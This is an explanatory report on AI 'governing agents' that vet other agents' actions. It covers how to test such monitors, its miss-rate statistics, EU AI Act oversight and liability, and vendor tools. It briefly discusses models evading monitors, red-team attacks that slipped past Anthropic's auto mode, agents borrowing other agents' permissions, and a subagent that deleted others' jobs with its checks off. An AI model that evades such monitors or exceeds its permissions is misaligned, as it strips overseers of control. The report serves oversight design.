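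Another reader asked how OpenAI tested its monitor against evasion. Williams replied that a model would first have to think of evading the monitor, and that for now the monitor should be able to detect this in the model's reasoning. But the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI therefore cannot assume that a monitor that worked in March will work as well on its next model.

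### Checks that do not need a third agent

A company can check its governing agent without adding another AI agent. It can plant test requests whose correct verdicts someone has decided in advance, then use ordinary software to compare the agent's verdicts with the correct ones. The test set should include both harmless and harmful requests.

If the judge catches all of 59 harmful test cases, the company can be about 95% confident that its miss rate on cases of that kind is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 cases without a miss. The cases must also resemble the production agent's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues warn that fixed examples written by people or other models can make a monitor look better than it is, because the bias is strongest when a model judges an action it has just produced.

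The same cases can show whether a second judge is worth paying for. Suppose two judges each miss 34 of 200 harmful cases (17%), including 20 (10%) that both miss. The correlation between their misses is then about 0.5. Replacing one of them with a less similar judge might help more than adding a third.

Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about two opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If the model accepts both, at least one answer must be wrong. A company could ask its judge, in separate conversations, whether an action falls within the user's request and whether it falls outside it, and treat two yeses as an error. This method cannot detect a mistake when the judge's two answers are consistent with each other.

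Tamper-resistant logs are another check. IT Brew reports that Gartner considers "robust metagovernance controls" on guardian agents essential, including real-time monitoring and timestamped logs that nobody can alter. Gartner's analysts warn that without independent safeguards, guardian agents could themselves introduce errors, security weaknesses and compliance problems.

The log of the governing agent's decisions is independent only if the agent cannot edit or delete it. The software that carries out tool calls should also keep its own list of them. A simple program can then compare the two records and raise an alarm if an action that needed approval ran without it. An unaltered log can still contain bad judgements, so someone has to read a sample of both the approvals and the refusals.

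Separate ownership keeps the check out of the hands of people who benefit from fast approvals and might weaken it. A product team with a deadline has a reason to add exceptions when the judge slows it down. Claude Code lets administrators fix the permission mode for a whole organisation, and Anthropic reports that Garner Health used this to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The same central settings can also turn auto mode off for everyone, so one administrator should not be able to change them alone. Different people should write the test cases and adjust the judge, because someone who did both could tune the judge to pass the tests.

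Testers from outside the company can go further, especially if they keep some of their tests secret. In a two-week pilot, Anthropic had Apollo Research add synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode. It did this mainly by giving the judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

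Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the secret set suggests that Anthropic had done more than patch the attacks it knew about.

A change that fixes some of a judge's misses can also cause new ones. Suppose a judge misses 120 of 1,000 attacks. A change that lets it catch half of those removes 60 misses, but if the judge also starts missing 2% of the 880 attacks it used to catch, that adds about 18. A company that retested only the old failures would overlook the new misses. It therefore needs to rerun the full set of tests, including those the judge used to pass, whenever it changes the judge's model, instructions or evidence.

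Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The published results also omit how many more harmless actions the stronger version blocked. Still, Apollo could run the judge and observe its failures directly, while METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's written report. A customer who wants similar evidence should ask the vendor for results on tests the vendor had not seen beforehand, along with the same version's false-positive rate.

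## Can a governing agent satisfy a duty of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act requires "natural persons" (human beings) to oversee high-risk AI systems, so neither a governing agent nor a chain of them can fulfil the duty without a person. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, though, and a governing agent can do much of the work that makes human oversight possible.

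### What the law requires, and from when

The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and the administration of justice, and an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider (the company that makes the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the company that uses the system). A governing agent could be either kind of measure.

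Article 14 also lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes this phrase to mean that the risk assessment determines whether a person has to approve an action in advance. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, so an AI could not be one of the two. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

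These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates, and *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists recruitment among the uses with the earlier date. A system already on the market when its date arrives is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Companies often give their agents new models and tools, so many older agents may not stay exempt for long.

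### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs at a company. A hiring agent reads their CVs, proposes 40 interviews and drafts 1,960 rejections. A governing agent checks each draft, and a recruiter is in charge of oversight. The left-hand column below summarises the five abilities in Article 14.

| The recruiter must be able to | The governing agent can | The recruiter still has to |
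|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Check every ranking and report odd patterns, such as a sudden rise in rejections of older applicants | Know what the system tends to get wrong, and decide whether a pattern is a fault |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Plant a few wrong rankings and report whether the recruiter noticed | Form an independent view |
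| Interpret its output correctly | Show each score beside the relevant lines of the CV | Decide what the score means for this job |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Hold a doubtful rejection and draft a correction | Make the decision |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Pause the hiring agent when something looks wrong | Have a stop button that works without the governing agent |

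The governing agent may make over-reliance worse. When one AI agent proposes a rejection and another approves it, the decision looks as if someone has already checked it twice, so the recruiter has to be wary of both agents.

Suppose the governing agent flags 60 of the rejections, and the recruiter reads those and sends the other 1,900 with one click. Article 14 might allow this if the risk assessment supports it, but Nannini and colleagues point out that a hiring agent also falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the applicant can usually ask for a person to intervene. A second AI's approval is still automated processing, and sending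 1,900 rejections with one click would hardly count as human involvement.

The recruiter would need about 65 hours to read all 1,960 rejections at two minutes each. If the governing agent presented the evidence clearly enough to cut this to 30 seconds each, the recruiter would need about 16 hours. Presenting the evidence this clearly is probably the most useful thing a governing agent can do here, provided that the recruiter actually reads the cases. To limit approval fatigue, the company would have to spread the work out and test the recruiter's attention.

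The recruiter also needs the authority to overrule the ranking. The Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), so a junior employee who cannot overrule the ranking would not qualify. Deployers must also tell people affected by certain decisions what role the system played. A governing agent could draft the explanation, but the employer has to make sure it gives the real reason for the decision and, presumably, mentions both agents.

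A governing agent that evaluates applicants may itself count as a high-risk system, even if its maker didn't intend this, because it helps decide who gets an interview. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that under draft guidance from the European Commission, a multi-purpose system such as an agent platform counts as high-risk unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. An employer should therefore check whether the vendor permits the governing agent's use in hiring.

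### Whether a person can step in soon enough

Nannini and colleagues distinguish review after an action, intervention during it, and continuous monitoring of the whole system. They count confirmation prompts before high-impact actions as intervention. They argue that later review is not enough when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. A rejection email is partly reversible because the company can write again the next day, but doing so is no use once it has filled the job. Holding all rejections for a few days would give the recruiter time to review them and would do little harm.

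Nannini and colleagues also want the system to work out which later steps depend on a held action and suspend only those, so that one pending decision doesn't stop everything else. While the recruiter considers one rejection, the agent could keep scheduling interviews for other applicants. After the decision, the system would check the suspended steps again, since circumstances may have changed.

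They add that blocking forbidden actions is not enough, because the right person must also make an informed decision about consequential ones. They argue that no existing system for controlling agents at work fully ensures this. For example, a score close to the cut-off should go to someone with the authority to judge it, even though the agent has permission to reject people. A governing agent that checks only whether the rules allow an action would miss this case.

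Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard for an agent in new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They add that close oversight is costly and removes some of the benefit of using an agent.

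A governing agent addresses part of this criticism, because it can react to problems nobody listed and work at the speed of the agent it governs. It cannot make an irreversible action reversible. The criticism applies much more to an agent that trades shares or controls a power grid than to one that screens applicants, because the company can delay the screening agent's emails. However, the recruiter cannot undo 900 wrong rejections by stopping the agent after it has sent them. A safe state for a hiring agent would mean that unsent messages stay unsent and every affected application stays open.

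Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act requires providers to design for oversight and specify measures, but doesn't clearly require deployers to put all those measures into practice. Deployers' monitoring duty depends largely on the provider's instructions. An employer could therefore buy a good governing agent and leave most of it switched off without clearly breaking the oversight rules.

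### Why monitoring an agent strains

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to the older principal-agent problem in economics. The principal is the person who delegates work, and the agent is the one who does it. The agent usually knows more about the work, so the principal monitors the agent. Even among people, this monitoring is incomplete, because it costs money and the principal often hired the agent for skills the principal lacks. A client may also be unable to judge an investment adviser's decision when it is made, because the facts needed to judge it do not exist yet.

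AI agents make each of these problems worse. They can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, the quality of their work may be hard to judge, and their mistakes can be hard to predict. Principals also lose some of their other tools. An employer can reward a human recruiter for good hires or dismiss one for breaking the rules, but a bonus does not motivate software. Kolt adds that human agents often fail because their interests differ from the principal's, whereas AI agents often fail because they cannot do the task well. Principals therefore have to rely more on monitoring, even though AI agents are harder to monitor.

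Kolt calls using AI agents as monitors "promising—though potentially perilous". Kolt raises the regress objection and also warns that if monitors lead people to trust agents more, a failure could do wider damage. Kolt's other objection is that monitoring only identifies problems and does not prevent them. This is true when a monitor reviews actions afterwards, but not when it must approve them first.

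### Guidance that accepts AI-assisted oversight

Expert guidance is more open to governing agents than the wording of Article 14, but it does not bind companies. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety that led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The tenth, on human oversight, starts from the view that people cannot approve every action in long, complex chains. It recommends that they instead make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

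The principle explicitly lists AI-assisted oversight as an acceptable method, alongside approval by a person, live monitoring and batch review. Developers should build in a way for agents to pause and ask for a decision, and deployers should choose the combination of methods that suits their work. Deployers can give an agent more freedom once it has a good record. In the hiring example, a company might start with a person reading every rejection and later relax this for the types of case the agent handles well, as far as data protection law allows.

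The Singapore report does not treat AI overseers as a full replacement for people. It warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight, and it calls for research on how to check such arrangements. The Singapore government's framework for agents, which is also guidance, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits users set themselves.

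More specific European guidance is coming. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and EU countries must take them into account when they set penalties. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*. European standards bodies are also drafting a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standard will be voluntary, but once the EU recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed in law to meet the requirements it covers.

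The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that a related request for information covered prompt injection, poisoned data, agents that game their instructions, and governance controls, and that its six priority areas included agents' identities. Comments were due by March 9. Microsoft replied that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue. These replies are companies' proposals, not a NIST standard, and the request created no duty of human oversight.

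### Who answers for a wrong approval

Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in their CV because they were caring for a parent. The hiring agent treats the gap as a sign of low commitment and drafts a rejection email, and the governing agent approves the email, which is then sent. The employer, the hiring agent's maker and the governing agent's maker could each blame the others.

The employer is the most obvious party for the applicant to pursue, because it chose to use the agents and made the hiring decision. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the highly autonomous agents they deploy, according to Nannini and colleagues. Buying a governing agent does not transfer that responsibility to its vendor, although a contract might let the employer recover some of its costs.

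The two makers may also be liable if their products are defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, explicitly covers software and AI, and it does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone. A patient harmed by a medical agent might therefore have a claim under it, but the rejected applicant would probably have to rely on employment or data protection law.

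A wrong approval does not by itself prove that the governing agent was defective. If its maker stated that it misses 17% of harmful actions, some misses are part of its normal performance. But an employer that knew the rate and still let the agent reject people without any other check could hardly argue that a wrong approval was unforeseeable.

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Access to test results and the power to change a system's design both matter. The proposal is not current law, but it leads to plausible answers in the applicant's case.

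| Reason for the wrong approval | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The employer never said that career breaks should not count against applicants | The employer |
| The employer turned off escalation to save time | The employer |
| The hiring agent passed on only part of the CV | The hiring agent's maker |
| Tests had shown that the governing agent misses this kind of error, and its maker did not disclose it | The governing agent's maker |

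If one company makes both agents, it cannot shift the blame between them. Buying them separately adds another party to any dispute.

American agency law offers another model. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, a principal is liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, an employer that never tested its governing agent might be liable for careless supervision. Applying the existing rules unchanged could instead reward companies for giving up control, because those rules tend to hold principals less responsible for agents they control less.

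### Blame and the record

Automated oversight can make it easier for a company to avoid blame, since the company can point to the agent's autonomy, to a second AI's approval, and then to the recruiter who clicked the button. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. The recruiter with 1,900 rejections on one screen is in this position, because the employer can name them as the responsible person even though they never had a fair chance to spot the mistake.

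Defenders of automated oversight can reply that agents leave better evidence than people do. Kolt observes that developers can make AI agents automatically record their activities in detail. A human recruiter who discards a CV may not record why, whereas a log can show which agent proposed the rejection, what information the governing agent had and why it approved. Nannini and colleagues want the record to cover the proposed action, the risk assessment, the person's decision and the outcome.

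The reply is convincing about what happened but less so about who should be held responsible. A log that shows only a click and a name may even strengthen the case against the recruiter. A fair log also has to record what the recruiter saw, how much time they had, how many other cases were waiting and whether they had the power to refuse. Those entries could show that the employer had set an impossible workload.

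The employer and its vendors usually hold these records, and the applicant may never learn that a governing agent was involved. Logged decisions make responsibility easier to trace only if someone outside the company, such as a court or a regulator, can obtain them and the company cannot secretly delete unfavorable ones.

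## What must be in place before relying on governing agents now?

A governing agent can judge only the actions that reach it, and its warnings help only if someone can act on them. A company therefore needs eight other things first. The table lists them in order of dependency.

| What must be in place | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| 1. A list of running agents, each with an owner | The company learns that an agent exists from the damage it did |
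| 2. A separate identity and minimal permissions for each agent | Several agents, or an agent and an employee, share one login |
| 3. Logs that link each request to the actions and results that followed | Nobody can trace a randomly chosen action back to a person's request |
| 4. A written policy on what counts as consent | Two managers disagree about whether a request allowed an action |
| 5. A sandbox that holds when the judge is wrong | Engineers routinely turn it off to get work done |
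| 6. The power to pause agents and undo their work | Stopping an agent leaves its subagents running |
| 7. People on call for escalations | A question from Friday evening waits until Monday |
| 8. A rule for when the governing agent is down | Nobody has ever switched it off to see what happens |

### Why they come in this order

The list comes first because a company cannot give an identity to an agent it has not found. The owner is a named person who answers for the agent's settings and behaviour. Microsoft calls this person a sponsor and advises customers to make sure an agent's access ends when it is no longer needed.

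Agents need identities before the company sets up logging, because a log without identities can record that a file was deleted but not which agent deleted it or for whom. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, since two copies can do different things. It also warns that an agent that lacks permission for an action may ask one that has it, and that models tend to accept such requests as legitimate. The company therefore has to check authority at every sensitive action, including those one agent takes for another.

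The logs have to include what agents tell each other. In an example from the Australian report, a contractor asks a chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A log of only the tool calls would show an ordinary booking, because the mistake happened in the handover. The report suggests testing the logs by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs, and measuring how long they take and what they get wrong.

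Once a company has logs, it can see how its staff phrase their requests and write a policy that fits. The policy should state who can consent to what, how specific the consent must be, how long it lasts, and which actions no user can permit. For instance, it might limit "clean up" to files the user created. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the judges made far fewer mistakes when each request stated its scope, which suggests that such a policy is worth writing.

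The sandbox then enforces the limits that no user can lift, even if the judge wrongly approves an action. The online version of Codex works this way, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Passwords and keys are available only during workspace setup and are removed before the agent starts, so the agent has none to steal even if the judge approves a theft. The agent also has no internet access by default. A container that still holds the keys offers much less protection. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could take anything inside such a container, including Codex's own login.

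A way to pause agents and undo their actions must be in place before people are put on call, because without it they can only watch. The Australian report recommends that a stop order to one agent also reach every agent it started, and that agents shut down by themselves after a set time in case the order fails to arrive. If someone withdraws a permission in the middle of a task, the change has to interrupt the agent at once.

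A company can also let agents change only what it can restore. Codex recommends read-only access when it opens a folder without version control. In its default local mode, it also stops the agent from editing the folder that holds the project's version history, because that history makes repair possible.

People on call need the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools or switch the work to manual, and they need to be reachable outside office hours. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days and comparable activity a year later that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. An agent under an attacker's control could do its damage just as quickly.

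The rule for outages comes last because it depends on the earlier requirements. In the cost example, the fleet of 1,000 agents sends the governing agent about 3,000 requests an hour. If the governing agent fails for an hour and people have to review those requests instead, the work will take them 50 hours at a minute per request. It is more realistic to let agents continue inside the sandbox, hold every request to leave it, and send only a few urgent cases to the person on call.

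Codex already blocks an action if its review fails or times out. This default suits coding, but an agent that orders hospital supplies could do harm by stopping. Its owner should decide in advance which orders may go ahead without a review.

All eight preconditions assume that one company controls every agent involved. The Australian report distinguishes this case from platforms where several organisations share rules, and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company whose purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent cannot read the other agent's logs or stop it, so internal work is a better place to start.

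### How ready companies are

The Australian report describes a lack of governance readiness as an increasingly important barrier to using interacting agents safely. It also says that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot predict. These judgements come from published research and consultation with practitioners, so they do not show what share of companies is ready. Gartner's 2025 poll of technology leaders does not show this either, because it measured how many had deployed agents, not how many were ready to govern them.

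Expertise alone does not make a company ready. When a subagent at Anthropic deleted other people's jobs, it was running without monitoring and with its permission checks turned off, so several preconditions failed at once. Companies also have trouble learning from each other's failures because public databases mostly record those that became news and, according to the Australian report, miss the subtler ones that companies discover internally.

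### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a deployment with many of these pieces and gives examples of its settings. Suppose an engineer there asks Codex to find out why a service keeps failing.

Codex first reads the service's logs, which a fixed rule allows without approval because the commands only look things up. Other rules block particular dangerous commands or require approval for them. Codex then edits the code inside its workspace, where the sandbox applies. Administrators permit only two sandbox settings, one that lets Codex read files and one that also lets it change files in the workspace. The engineer cannot override this restriction.

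Next, Codex looks for help online. Its web searches return only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, which reduces the risk of hostile instructions on a live page. If a command tries to connect to a website, the network policy allows expected sites, blocks others such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval from Auto-review for unfamiliar ones.

Codex works under a login tied to OpenAI's company account. It logs the engineer's request, each approval decision, tool results and every connection the network policy allowed or blocked. If security software on the engineer's computer reports something unusual, a second AI agent reads these logs to work out what the engineer and Codex were trying to do. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

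OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or interrupts work and where the settings need adjusting. It can try different settings on different teams while keeping a common baseline.

Codex does not provide all of this by default. Log export is off, and even when a customer turns it on, the logs leave out the text of users' requests unless someone changes another setting. Without that text, a reviewer can see what the agent did but not what the user asked for. OpenAI records the text internally but advises customers to do so only if their policy allows it, because requests can contain source code and private data. If the agent has no network access, the logs cannot leave the computer until someone permits the connection used to export them.

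The account is a useful model for settings, but it does not report how many harmful actions those settings stopped or how OpenAI would undo one that got through. OpenAI's engineers also know how Codex works and can usually tell when it has gone wrong, but a customer's sales department may not.

### Introducing a governing agent in stages

A company should first run the governing agent without any powers. It receives real requests and records its verdicts, while the production agents continue under the existing approvals. The Australian report recommends starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as trust in the controls grows.

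People then compare the governing agent's verdicts with their own. They should decide before seeing the agent's verdicts and have plenty of time to do so, because hurried approvals are a poor standard for judging the agent.

If a company has 100 agents and their requests follow the same pattern as OpenAI's, its governing agent would judge about 100,000 requests in two weeks and refuse about 1,000. People could read every refusal in about 33 hours, at two minutes each, and learn how many were wrong. Harmful actions that the agent approved are much harder to find this way. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen approvals and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of approvals were harmful. Almost 300 approved actions could still be harmful, so the company also needs planted test cases.

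In the second stage, the governing agent may block irreversible actions, while existing human approvals stay in place. A miss does the most harm when the action is irreversible, and few actions are. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own traffic, a fleet taking a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the governing agent would wrongly block 32 of them.

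The riskiest step is letting a governing agent's approval replace a person's, because this removes an existing check. An agent that can only block actions adds a check, so the company is no worse protected when the agent misses something, as long as people do not become less careful because it is there.

That step belongs in the third stage. The company can first let the governing agent block reversible actions too, then let it approve actions that are easy to undo, and later extend it to other teams. Each extension needs its own test, because a judge that detects a bad code deletion may miss a bad email to a customer.

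The company should also test the agents together, since agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. The Australian report suggests deliberately causing faults, such as a missing subagent, a delayed reply or two tools that contradict each other, and checking whether the system recovers or makes things worse. Switching off the governing agent during such a test would show whether the outage rule works.

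### How many test cases are enough

The earlier figures of 59 and 299 test cases, for miss rates under 5% and 1%, come from a short calculation. If a judge misses a share *m* of harmful actions and the test cases are independent, its chance of catching all *n* of them is

`(1 − m)ⁿ`

A judge with a 5% miss rate has only a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 cases, which is why a clean result gives 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The general formula is

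`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)`

which gives 58.4 for a 5% miss rate and 298.1 for 1%, before rounding up. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases. A hundred cases without a miss, for example, show a rate below about 3%.

A test that allows a few misses needs more cases to support the same conclusion.

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show a miss rate under 5% | Cases needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
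|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A good judge will often fail the shortest test. A judge with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases, but a 55% chance of missing no more than two out of 124. The company has to choose the size of the test in advance, because if it adds cases after each miss until the judge passes, a bad judge will pass too often.

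The cases also have to be independent. Five versions of the same branch deletion with different file names are closer to one case than to five. If a test has 300 cases in groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, it provides only as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent cases. Catching all 300 would then show a miss rate below about 3% instead of 1%.

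Real harmful actions are the best test cases, but they are scarce. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the fleet of 1,000 agents would produce 299 harmful requests in about six weeks, and people would still have to find them all. A company with ten agents would need more than two years to collect 59 of them, so in practice it has to use synthetic cases.

Synthetic cases are weaker evidence because the 95% confidence applies only to actions like the ones in the test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) treats this as a question of validity, meaning whether an assessment measures what it claims to. People who invent cases tend to think of obvious dangers, which the judge's instructions probably cover already. An invented case may also leave out the long, confusing conversation that leads to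 a real mistake. Both problems may help explain why auto mode did worse on real overeager actions than on invented leaks.

A company can make its synthetic cases more realistic by basing them on its own near misses. The Australian report also suggests taking cases from past activity and having people determine the right answers without time pressure. The company should keep results for real and synthetic cases separate, because good results on many easy synthetic cases can hide poor results on a few real ones.

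### What companies can buy

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review are already in use, but each covers only its maker's own agent. Microsoft has released some tools meant to cover agents from many makers, and has only announced or previewed others.

| Microsoft function | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Lists agents and lets administrators watch and control them | Generally available since May 1, 2026 |
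| Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents | Detect risky agents and limit what they can reach | General release scheduled from July 2026 |
| Project Perception | Runs teams of security agents | Preview |
| Guardian Agents | Investigate and contain risky agents | Announced on October 19, 2026 as part of Project Perception |
| Agent checks in Intune | Keep devices with unapproved agents away from company data | Preview in November 2026 |

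*Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the date for Agent 365 and announces previews of further functions. *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the July schedule. Microsoft's *Project Perception* product page labels that system "now in preview". A customer should therefore treat Guardian Agents as a preview feature unless Microsoft confirms otherwise.

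The released functions help mainly with the first two preconditions. Microsoft says administrators can use the list of agents to quarantine an unapproved agent, cutting it off from users, other agents and company resources. They can also limit an agent to part of its user's permissions and check afterwards what access it received, according to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026). But Microsoft says its risk detection covers agents that use its identity system, so the detection could miss a home-made agent with a borrowed login.

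Microsoft is trying to close this gap with the controls it announced in October. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, reports that Microsoft's discovery tools now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex. Microsoft is also extending its identities to these agents and to unknown agents that its sensors find.

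The system then gives each agent a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or company intended. At first, the system might restrict the agent to read-only access. At higher scores, it can hold important actions for a person's approval, and at the highest, it isolates or stops the agent. When the score changes, the Guardian Agents also investigate and can recommend containment or apply it themselves.

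Scoring an agent is different from judging each action before it runs. A score can combine signals from many systems and reveal a gradual change, but it may rise too late to stop an agent whose first bad action is a large deletion. A company would still need to require approval before an agent makes permanent changes.

Microsoft has given these tools more independence over time. In July, *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) observed that the system's value lay in acting by itself, but that Microsoft still kept a person involved in those actions. The Guardian Agents announced three months later can contain another agent without a person's approval, although Riley notes that people still control the policy and the approval rules.

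Buyers should check the release status of each function before they plan around it. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, reviewed Microsoft's November announcements about managing computers and found that almost everything was in preview or private preview. Burgerhout treats private previews as a sign of where Microsoft is heading and leaves them out of rollout plans, since most customers cannot use them yet.

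### Actions that makers still leave to people

AI companies still want people to check some kinds of work. Anthropic includes high-stakes infrastructure changes among these. OpenAI advises users to treat code from Codex like any other proposed change by running tests and reading the diff before accepting it. Under its policy, Auto-review rejects actions it rates as a critical risk, so users who need those actions have to carry them out another way.

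OpenAI also requires approval for every call that a connected app labels as destructive. Because this protection depends on the label, a company should check that its own tools are labeled correctly. If Auto-review is on, the reviewing agent may answer the approval request instead of a person, so a company that wants a person to approve deletions in its customer database has to set that up explicitly.

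The Australian report gives a broader list of actions that still need human review: those that are high-impact, irreversible, external or new, and those where the system has little confidence in its judgement. It also recommends reserving a share of ordinary decisions for people, so they keep the skills to judge the difficult ones.
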